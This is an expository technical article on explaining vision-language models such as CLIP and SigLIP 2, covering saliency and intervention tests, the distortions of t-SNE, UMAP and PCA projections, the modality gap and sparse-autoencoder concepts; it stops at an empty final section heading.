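# Embedding projections, saliency maps, probes and similarity heatmaps as explanations of vision-language models

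## Vision-language models and what an explanation of them can claim

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and either scores how well they match or generates text about the image. Engineers use the first kind mostly for image search and classification, and the second for writing captions and answering questions about images. Both kinds compute with long lists of numbers that people can't read directly, so researchers have built tools that turn the numbers into something a person can look at. Four are in common use: plots of embeddings (the vectors a model computes for images and texts), saliency maps that score each pixel or word by its importance to one output, analyses of the model's internal states, and heatmaps that color an image by its similarity to a phrase. The resulting pictures can look similar but support different claims, and telling those claims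 apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### Dual encoders

A dual encoder processes images and text in two separate networks and compares only their outputs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made the design popular. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still describes dual-encoder training as the dominant way to learn general-purpose visual representations.

The image network is usually a vision transformer, which first cuts the image into equal squares called patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position to produce a patch token. Many CLIP models also add a class token, which starts out the same for every image and whose final vector serves as the embedding of the whole image.

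The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, parallel units called attention heads move information between tokens: for every token, a head computes weights over all the tokens, which sum to one, and mixes what it reads from them in those proportions. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector and overwrite nothing. The final class token is therefore a sum, and Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write it out. Leaving aside a normalization step, it reads:

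image embedding = P · (initial class token) + Σ P · (attention output of layer l) + Σ P · (MLP output of layer l)

Here P is a matrix that maps into the shared image-text space, and the sums run over the layers. Each term is one component's direct effect, which excludes any effect the component has by changing the input of later layers.

Attention can repeatedly mix information from elsewhere in the picture into each token. By the last layer, a token may therefore not describe its own square, which matters when interpreting any heatmap.

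On the text side, CLIP breaks a caption into word pieces, runs them through a second transformer and keeps the vector at the end-of-text position. The match score between an image vector u and a text vector v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors, since dividing by the lengths cancels them out.

What puts matching images and texts at small angles is contrastive training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N² similarities, of which N belong to true pairs and N² − N to mismatches. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and text j, the loss for image i is

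−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

The loss is small when the true caption scores much higher than the others in the batch. The learned temperature τ sets how much a given difference in score affects the loss. A second loss of the same form compares each caption with all the images in the batch, and training minimizes the average of the two. CLIP's batches held 32,768 image-caption pairs.

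The current standard encoder, Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2, differs from CLIP in two ways. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) treats every image-text combination in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question, so captions don't compete with each other for probability. It also has no class token. A final attention layer pools the patch tokens into one vector, so methods that read CLIP's class token need adapting. In both families, the image-text loss applies only to the pooled vectors, and no term in it requires the token over a dog to lie near the word "dog".

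A trained dual encoder can classify images without further training. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a cow.", embeds all the sentences, and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labeled training images. Using this template instead of the bare category name added 1.3 points, which they attributed to the training captions being mostly full sentences and rarely single words. Averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

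To get probabilities, the model multiplies the similarities by a scale factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies the softmax function, the same normalization as in the loss. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with the cow sentence, 0.25 with a horse sentence and 0.20 with a sheep sentence. At a scale of 100, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%, so a small difference in cosine similarity can produce a probability close to 100%. Unlike the similarity, the probability depends on which other categories the user listed, so an explanation of the similarity need not hold for the probability.

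### Generative models

A generative vision-language model generates its answer as text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu et al., 2025) describes the most common design as a vision encoder joined to a large language model by a bridge module, or connector. The vision encoder often comes from a dual encoder such as SigLIP 2. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranked pairings of encoder and language model, and the top nine all used SigLIP 2 encoders.

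*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the dimensions at each step for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. An image of 896 × 896 pixels is divided into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. After encoding the patches, the model averages each 4 × 4 block, which leaves 256 visual tokens, and a linear projection brings these to the width of the language model. Each visual token corresponds to an area 56 pixels across, so a map drawn over the tokens can be no finer. The language model then handles the image much as it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model, as sitting in the context like the embedding of any other token. The decoder attends to the image tokens and the question together and produces the answer one token at a time.

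Newer families vary the route, and the variations decide which tools apply:

- Qwen3-VL merges 2 × 2 patch vectors into one token, but it also takes features from three levels of its SigLIP 2 encoder and adds them inside the first three decoder layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Image information enters at several depths.
- In the model of the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), 12 of the 48 decoder layers read the visual tokens through a separate attention step. The other 36 have no direct access to them.
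- Most Gemma 4 models have a vision encoder, but the 12B version has none. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single matrix multiplication that sends raw 48 × 48-pixel patches straight into the language model, so there is no separate encoder to examine.
- Qwen3.5, in its 2B version, uses ordinary full attention in only six of 24 text layers, as *ReLoop-UME* (2026) notes, which limits any method that reads full attention weights.

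When a model generates a written answer, researchers also have to choose which number to explain. They usually take the probability of one answer token, the difference between the scores of a right and a wrong token, or the likelihood of the whole answer. For a dual encoder, the obvious choice is the similarity between the image and the text.

### Three different claims

A model might strongly match a photograph of a cow in a meadow with the text "a photo of a cow". Researchers could then report three findings about how the model handles that picture, all of which can be true and none of which implies another. One researcher might show that the model's internal state can be used to tell whether the picture was taken outdoors, which is a claim about what the model represents. Another might paint over the grass and find that the score falls, which shows that the output depends on the grass.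 A third might find that the patch tokens over the cow lie closer to the text vector for "cow" than the tokens over the sky do, which shows a resemblance between a region and a text.

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's frozen states to see whether they can detect a property there. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model does not use the property at all.

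Embedding projections show representation, meaning which inputs the model places near one another. Saliency maps estimate dependence for one output at a time. Analysis of internal states covers both representation and dependence, since probes test what is represented and work on attention heads measures what each head contributes to the output. Similarity heatmaps show resemblance.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

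Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person. People often confuse the two. They argue that human ratings measure only plausibility, because anyone able to judge an explanation's faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

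An explanation can help users without reflecting how the model works. A hypothetical system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions.

Comparing an explanation with human annotations has a similar weakness. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the model recognizes the car partly from the road, a map that highlights the road is correct, but it scores lower on a test that counts only what falls inside the car's outline.

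No one can observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating it an open problem, because researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the conclusions can change with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful. Madsen and colleagues give a testable definition with two conditions. The first, agreement, requires an explanation to predict how much an intervention will change the output, within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or states that the intervention produces. Most of the problems with the tests below concern validity.

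### Interventions

Occlusion is the simplest test. The researcher covers part of the image with gray, blur or some other filler, runs the model again and takes the difference:

effect of region i = score(full image) − score(image with region i covered)

Covering part of an image and measuring the change in score requires no access to the model's internals. But a gray square makes a photograph unusual, and part of the change may be a response to that. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, note that heavy masking leaves images unrecognizable and captions ambiguous. Redundancy causes a different problem. If a photograph shows two cows in a meadow, covering either one may not change the score, even though covering both would lower it sharply.

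Ablation applies the same idea to the model's components. The researcher removes the output of an attention head or layer, or replaces it with its average over many images. Using the average usually disrupts the model less, because later layers rarely receive a vector of zeros normally. The result also depends on whether later layers receive the change. Gandelsman and colleagues replace only a component's direct effect, its own term in the sum, so later layers run as before. Removing the component from the running model also measures its influence through those layers.

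State replacement, which most papers call activation patching, copies an internal state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a text example in which the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris" and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". A third run repeats the target prompt but takes the state at one layer and position from the source run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that state is enough to produce at least part of the difference between the two outputs. The same method works on images. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in a vision transformer that counts objects, copying one object's middle-layer token from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the count from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1.

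A common variant damages the image first. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the visual tokens to push accuracy down to chance, then restores one component to its clean value. The measure Δ is the score of the correct answer token minus that of an incorrect one:

indirect effect = Δ(restored) − Δ(noisy)

total effect = Δ(clean) − Δ(noisy)

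If Δ is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the noisy run and 2 after the repair, the component recovers 3 of the 5 points lost, or 60%.

What the result means depends on how much of the model's internal state one replaces. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) gave nine generative models pictures with unusual colors, such as a blue banana, and inserted the states from a run on a yellow one. Replacing the states at every position of one layer changed 60 to 84% of answers from the color shown to the usual one. This is not very surprising, because the later layers then received only states from the yellow-banana run. Replacing the states of the text tokens alone is a more informative test. It changed 0 to 2% of answers, so the text positions at that layer were not enough to determine the color.

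### Deletion and insertion

These interventions test one region or component at a time. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests that score a whole saliency map. Deletion removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records the model's probability for the class after each step. If the map is right, the probability drops quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. The figures below, invented for illustration, compare two maps of the same image.

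| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Each area is the sum of the strips between neighboring points. For the deletion curve of map A, that is 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) ≈ 0.29. Map A scores better on both tests. The formal statement in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the calculation uses only the order of the pixels. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order therefore get the same score, even if one rates a patch a hundred times as important as the next and the other rates it only slightly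 higher.

The insertion and deletion tests use different fillers. Petsiuk and colleagues found that restoring pixels onto a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval region on a flat background as a balloon. They chose blur for insertion because it avoids the sharp edges. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so they used a constant color there. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists other choices that affect the outcome, including the size of the pieces removed and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. Areas from two papers are comparable only if all these choices match.

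A generative model may have no class probability to track. *Saliency-R1* (2026), working with Qwen2.5-VL, instead tracks the average log-likelihood of the model's own answer, rescaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the untouched image scores 1. The rescaling matters because a language model can predict much of a sentence from its grammar, without the image.

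## Embedding projections and the shape of the shared space

The default CLIP models encode each image and caption as an embedding of 512 numbers. An embedding projection turns thousands of these vectors into a scatter plot with one dot per input. Two coordinates can't preserve all the distances between 512-dimensional vectors, so every projection method loses some information, and the three in common use (PCA, t-SNE and UMAP) lose different information.

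### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, then finds the direction along which they vary most and, at right angles to it, the direction of greatest remaining variance. It plots each embedding by its coordinates along these two directions. Two points can be closer together in the plot than their embeddings are, but never farther apart. Analysts usually report the share of the total variance that the two directions cover. If that share is 15%, the plot omits most of what distinguishes the inputs.

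### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, gives up on distances and tries to preserve neighborhoods. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure as follows.

1. For each point x_i, the algorithm converts the distances to all other points into affinities that sum to one:

 p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

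2. The width σ_i decides how quickly affinity falls off with distance. The user doesn't set it directly. The user chooses a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbors that should count for each point, and the algorithm adjusts σ_i until the entropy of the affinities equals log₂(perplexity). At a perplexity of 30, the affinities are as spread out as they would be over 30 equally close neighbors. Points in crowded regions therefore get a small σ_i and isolated points a large one.

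3. The algorithm averages the two directions, so that P_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n points.

4. It places the dots y_i in the plane and computes affinities for them with a different formula:

 Q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This function falls off more slowly than the one in step 1, so moderately distant points can sit far apart in the plot, leaving room for close neighbors.

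5. It moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of affinities:

 KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

The KL divergence heavily penalizes separating points that are neighbors in the original space, because P_ij is large for them, but it penalizes placing distant points side by side much less. The search also stops at a local minimum, so a different starting position can produce a different plot of the same data.

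UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in 2018, links each point only to its k nearest neighbors. The weight of a link is exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i), where d_ij is the distance and ρ_i is the distance from point i to its closest neighbor. The closest neighbor therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. In the projection, linked dots attract each other and randomly sampled pairs repel. UMAP treats each pair separately, whereas t-SNE normalizes over all pairs of dots.

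### Two datasets with one plot

Suppose two models each embed the same four photographs, two of cows and two of buses, as unit vectors. In model A, the cosine is 0.9 within each pair and 0.5 across pairs. In model B, it is 0.5 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos, and the table shows how step 1 transforms it if 2σ² = 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
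|---|---|---|
| Cosine within a pair | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cosine across pairs | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Squared distance within a pair | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Squared distance across pairs | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| exp(−squared distance), within | 0.819 | 0.368 |
| exp(−squared distance), across | 0.368 | 0.165 |
| Affinity to the partner | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Affinity to each other photo | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The affinity to the partner is 0.819 / (0.819 + 2 × 0.368) = 0.53 for model A and 0.368 / (0.368 + 2 × 0.165) = 0.53 for model B. All the squared distances in B are larger by 0.8, which multiplies every exponential by exp(−0.8/2σ²). This factor cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. It cancels at every σ, so the perplexity search also finds the same σ for both models. At a perplexity of 2, σ is about 0.46, and each photo has an affinity of 0.77 to its partner and 0.11 to each of the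 others.

From this point on, t-SNE works with identical numbers for both models, so it can produce the same plots for both. But two photos of cows are only as similar in model B as a cow and a bus are in model A. An engineer who treats any cosine above 0.4 as "same subject" would accept all six pairs in A and only the two correct ones in B, and the plot would not show this difference.

PCA does respond to the difference, since its first component separates cows from buses in both models but covers 82% of the variance in A and 57% in B. UMAP behaves like t-SNE here if the user selects cosine distance (1 − cos), a common choice for embeddings. The distances are 0.1 and 0.5 in A and 0.5 and 0.9 in B, and subtracting ρ_i leaves 0 and 0.4 in both. With Euclidean distance, the constant doesn't cancel exactly in general.

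### How much a cluster plot can establish

Bergam and colleagues turned this cancellation into a general result about clusters. They measure cluster strength with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 means almost no separation. In the example above, the photos score 0.55 in model A and 0.25 in model B. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is only ε times the original, even though t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both at every perplexity. Even a plot with a silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score barely above 0.

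Shrinking all the distances by the same factor doesn't change a t-SNE plot, because σ_i shrinks with them. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change it either. One can therefore shrink the distances almost to zero and then add 1 to every squared distance, which makes the points nearly equidistant but leaves the plot the same. Bergam and colleagues did this with gene-activity data from 2,638 blood cells, and the plots of the original and altered data were hard to tell apart.

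Their second theorem concerns instability. If nearly equidistant data can produce every possible t-SNE plot, then tiny changes to such data can turn any plot into any other. The researchers started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, and got very different plots. High-dimensional data is often nearly equidistant, because distances between random points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows.

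Adding a single point can hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE correctly displayed as two groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In high dimensions, the average is closer to almost every point than the points are to one another. For equidistant points, the squared distance to the average is about half the squared distance between any two. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbor of nearly every other point and absorbed much of the affinity that had held the clusters together.

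The attack is weaker on real data, but its effect is still visible. In a plot of 2,225 BBC news articles embedded with the language model RoBERTa, halving the silhouette score took about 220 added points. An analyst can add much the same kind of points without intending to mislead, by plotting the average embedding of each category next to the individual images.

t-SNE has the opposite problem with outliers, which it places too close to the rest of the data. However extreme a point is, the plot can separate it from the rest by a gap of at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (counting that width as at least one unit). This is because step 1 makes each point's affinities sum to one, so even the most isolated point has the same total affinity as any other, and the algorithm draws it toward its neighbors. The gaps Bergam and colleagues observed were usually far below this limit. In a sample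 of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while PCA kept most of the frauds apart.

t-SNE plots are still informative. Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora and colleagues, had already proved that when data contains compact, well-separated clusters, t-SNE displays them. The new theorems concern the reverse inference, from a clustered plot back to the data. The impostors also keep the order of all the distances, so a point's nearest neighbor in the original is still its nearest neighbor in the impostor. The impostor's plot accurately shows whether a model groups cows with cows, but it exaggerates how distinct the groups are.

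Bergam and colleagues note that the cancellation may help to filter out noise. When they embedded two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became nearly uniform, but t-SNE still found both clusters. Despite the exaggeration, the plot is reasonable evidence that groups exist if other checks agree, but it is poor evidence of how far apart they are. A plot without groups is weak evidence that the data has none, because Yang and colleagues found in 2021 that t-SNE fails to display some well-clustered real datasets as clusters.

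UMAP had similar weaknesses in the same experiments, although Bergam and colleagues' theorems don't cover it. Its plots of the real and impostor cell data looked similar except for the positions of the clusters. Adding a single point changed its plots less than t-SNE's, but adding several could still reshape the clusters. UMAP tended to place distant outliers deep inside clusters, while t-SNE usually left them at the edge.

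### Measuring the quality of a projection

Researchers have numerical measures of how well a plot preserves the original data. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara used five of them in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (November 2026).

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Are a dot's nearest neighbors in the plot also close neighbors in the data? |
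| Continuity | Do a point's nearest neighbors in the data stay close in the plot? |
| Steadiness | Do the clusters in the plot exist in the data? |
| Cohesiveness | Do the clusters in the data stay together in the plot? |
| Scale-normalized stress | How much do distances in the plot differ from those in the data, after rescaling? |

Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of the neighbors, so they would give the same plot the same score whether it came from the original dataset or from an impostor. A high score therefore can't show that the clusters are strong. Stress compares actual distances, so it can reveal the difference between the two datasets.

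Hasan and colleagues tested whether projections keep good scores after small changes to the data. They used five datasets: photos of objects, handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, and two collections of gene activity in single cells. They resampled each dataset, added noise, or duplicated some of its outliers, ten times at each strength, and ran t-SNE and UMAP with five random seeds on every altered version. t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness and continuity than UMAP, but small changes still distorted some of its plots. On one of the cell datasets, duplicating outliers equal to 2% of the points scattered one cell type into another. On the other, a small amount of noise blurred developmental paths that had been clear in the original plot, and the scores of both methods fell substantially.

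Duplicating 1% of the points in the second cell dataset left only one of several developmental paths clearly visible under PCA, so PCA was not a safe alternative. PCA displays outliers faithfully, which helped with the fraudulent records, but this also lets outliers determine the axes. None of the five datasets contains embeddings from a vision-language model, so the exact figures don't apply to such models, but the procedure does. An analyst can repeat a projection on resampled data with several seeds and trust only the groups that keep appearing.

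Nonlinear projections are also hard to interpret because the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no fixed meaning, and no simple formula connects a dot's position to its embedding. *FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) treats the projection as a black box and explains it by fitting a linear map from the original features to the plane around each point. The map shows which features move the dot, in which direction, and how much the projection stretches or compresses the neighborhood. This works well when the features have names, such as age or income. For CLIP, it would show that a coordinate of the embedding, such as the 212th, matters, and someone would still have to find out what that coordinate stands for.

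### The modality gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used UMAP to plot CLIP's embeddings of image-caption pairs and drew a line between the two members of each pair. The images formed one cluster and the captions another, with the lines crossing the space between them, even though CLIP's training is supposed to bring matching images and captions together. The researchers found the same split, which they called the modality gap, in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

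Given what UMAP can do to distances, the plot alone would be weak evidence. Measurements in the full space confirm the gap, however. Liang and colleagues computed the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding, known as the centroid distance, and got 0.82 for CLIP. Because the vectors have length one, this number translates into cosines:

(centroid distance)² = average image–image cosine + average text–text cosine − 2 × average image–text cosine

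The square of 0.82 is 0.67, and half of that is 0.34, so two inputs of the same kind are on average 0.34 more similar than an image and a text. That is a large difference for a model in which a few hundredths can decide a classification.

The other common measure is linear separability, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell image embeddings from text embeddings and tested on new ones. An accuracy of 50% means the two kinds overlap completely, and 100% means a flat boundary separates them. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, found 100% accuracy for a 128-dimensional version of CLIP fine-tuned with the standard loss, which had a centroid distance of 0.66.

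The gap also lies almost entirely along one direction. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, ran PCA on image and text embeddings together for 23 combinations of dataset and CLIP or SigLIP encoder. The first component accounted for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text centroids, and position along it separated images from texts perfectly. The horizontal axis of a joint PCA plot for such a model therefore shows whether an input is an image or a text, which the analyst already knows. Plotting images and texts separately, or subtracting each group's average embedding first, lets both axes show differences in content.

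### Competing accounts of the gap

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to random initialization. A neural network's embeddings fill only a narrow cone of the space. In three trained networks, the average cosine between the embeddings of two unrelated inputs was 0.47 to 0.56, whereas evenly spread vectors would average about zero. In an untrained image network, it was 0.99. When the researchers initialized a network 25 times, its embeddings of the same data formed 25 different cones. CLIP has two encoders, so it starts with two cones, and the gap exists before training.

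To test why training doesn't close the gap between image and text embeddings, Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings toward each other and recomputed the contrastive loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap narrowed. At higher temperatures, narrowing the gap no longer raised the loss, and fine-tuning at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a simulation with six image-text pairs, closing the gap raised the loss only when two of the pairs were mismatched, with each image closer to the other's caption. Real training data contains many near-duplicates and wrong captions that could have the same effect.

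To separate the effects of initialization and training, Liang and colleagues trained CLIP twice from scratch on a smaller dataset. With ordinary initialization, the distance between the image and text centroids grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second run, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the starting distance to 0.04. The distance then grew to 0.75 during training. Training can therefore create a gap by itself, but the gap is larger when the embeddings start far apart.

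Fahim and colleagues removed every cause proposed so far. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders identical images, and aligned the two cones at the start. After 1,200 passes over 2,048 images, the loss was zero and every image was correctly matched to its copy, but a linear classifier could still separate the two encoders' embeddings with perfect accuracy. Since there was only one modality, they proposed the name "contrastive gap" and attributed it to embeddings that occupy too little of a high-dimensional space. Consistent with this explanation, when they fine-tuned CLIP with the standard loss, the distance between centroids grew with the number of dimensions, from 0.10 in 32 dimensions to 0.31 in 64 and 0.66 in 128.

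The one-modality experiment shows that contrastive training alone can make two sets of embeddings separable, which is less than the new name suggests. Separability requires only a small, consistent offset. The experiment doesn't explain why the final distance between centroids is 0.82 in CLIP, more than ten times the 0.06 it produced. Starting position, temperature and mismatched pairs remain plausible reasons for the rest. Sharma and Saxena list others from the literature, including an imbalance of information, since a photograph shows details, such as the color of a wall, that its caption leaves out. More than one of these explanations could be true. Generative models may need a separate explanation. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) traces the gap in models such as PaliGemma to visual tokens that are semantically denser than text tokens.

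### Whether the gap matters for the output

How a wide empty space in a plot affects results depends on the task, even though it looks like a defect. When a user searches for the best caption for a photo with embedding x, adding the same vector g to every caption embedding changes every score by the same amount, x · g, so the order of the captions stays the same. A gap of this kind can be any width without affecting the search, provided that nobody rescales the vectors afterward.

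If captions and photos share one search index, however, the gap directly affects the results, because it raises the scores of one kind of candidate regardless of content. Sharma and Saxena used three tasks to test several ways of reducing the gap. Two are search tasks, scored from 0 to 1.

| Change to the embeddings | Classification accuracy | Retrieval between images and texts (mean recall) | Search in a mixed index (NDCG@10) |
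|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each kind's average along the gap direction | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction and rescale to length one | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each kind's full average and rescale | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Every change improved the mixed search and worsened ordinary retrieval at least slightly. Some changes improved classification and others worsened it. The effect of the mildest change, subtracting a fixed offset from each image embedding, partly explains these results. Category names sit at different positions along the gap direction, so the offset favors some categories over others. It changed 27% of the predictions. Many of these went from wrong to right and somewhat more went from right to wrong, so overall accuracy fell by only about two points.

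The size of the gap also predicts quality poorly. When Fahim and colleagues added terms to the loss that spread the embeddings out, the centroid distance fell from 0.66 to 0.08. Classification improved on average, but the share of images whose caption ranked first in a search fell from 28% to 26%. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared models of different sizes and found that the gap mostly shrinks as the encoders grow, while classification accuracy rises and then falls.

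### Links that a plot misses

If images and captions occupy separate regions, something else in the space must connect a photo of a giraffe with the word. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, often called concepts:

embedding ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c, with almost all weights z equal to zero

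Training adjusts the directions d until the sums reproduce the original embeddings as closely as possible. A researcher then labels a direction by inspecting the inputs on which it has a large weight.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such networks on 600,000 embeddings each from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. The networks had 4,096 available directions and typically used five per input. The researchers found concepts such as pasta with broccoli, people getting haircuts, captions about blue objects, and captions with speculative words like "maybe" and "would".

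The learned directions are only partly reproducible. Across five training runs with different random seeds, the average match between the sets of directions was 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. The 512 most-used directions, which carry about 99% of the total weight, matched at 0.92. Findings about common concepts are therefore much more reliable than findings about rare ones, although some directions for rare concepts, such as yaks, are interpretable.

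Most concepts were active only for images or only for captions, which looks like the modality gap again. But when Papadimitriou and colleagues used each concept's direction by itself to classify inputs as image or text, a substantial number did hardly better than chance. These directions are nearly at right angles to the gap and point toward a meaning that both kinds of input could share, even though only one kind ever activates each of them.

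As an explanation, Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that the autoencoder's selection step exaggerates small differences. Suppose that captions about giraffes have a dot product of 0.32 with some direction, that photos of giraffes have 0.28, and that a direction needs about 0.30 to be among the five selected. The autoencoder would then activate the direction for the captions but never for the photos, and the concept would count as text-only even though the direction fits both almost equally well.

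To find connections across the gap, they compute a bridge score for each pair of concepts i and j:

bridge score = average of (weight of i in the image × weight of j in its caption) × (d_i · d_j)

The score is high if the two concepts tend to be active for matching images and captions and also point in similar directions. In SigLIP, for example, one concept is active for photos of many disorganized objects. Its strongest bridges are to text concepts that are active for captions about a large group of vases and a line of elephants. The captions share the idea of "many", though the objects they name have little in common.

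Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this picture in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. They argue that a standard sparse autoencoder misses concepts that images and texts share. They tested this on artificial data with known concepts. When images and texts shared concepts, the standard method recovered the concepts' pattern of use with a score of 0.29. A version that adds a small reward for similar weights for an image and its caption scored 0.52. When images and texts had no identical directions, both versions did equally well, so the reward did not create false shared concepts.

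When applied to six real encoders, the modified version found concepts that are active for both images and texts. According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, these shared concepts carry the entire signal that matches images with captions, while concepts specific to either images or texts account for the gap. Removing the specific concepts closed the gap without harming performance. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) gives theoretical support for the criticism. It shows that, under certain assumptions, whenever a dictionary split by modality exists, there is also one that isn't split and aligns images and texts better. The evidence now favors the view that the strict division into image concepts and text concepts is partly a product of the tool. Both camps agree that the directions connecting the meaning of images and texts are largely independent of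 the gap.

A scatter plot hides these directions. The gap between images and text dominates a joint PCA plot, and "giraffe" is one of hundreds of directions that each account for little of the variance. In a UMAP plot, the photo and its caption fall in separate clusters, and their positions don't show what they share. Papadimitriou and colleagues built an interactive tool that arranges the concepts with UMAP, but had to draw the bridges between them as lines on top.

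### From many inputs to one output

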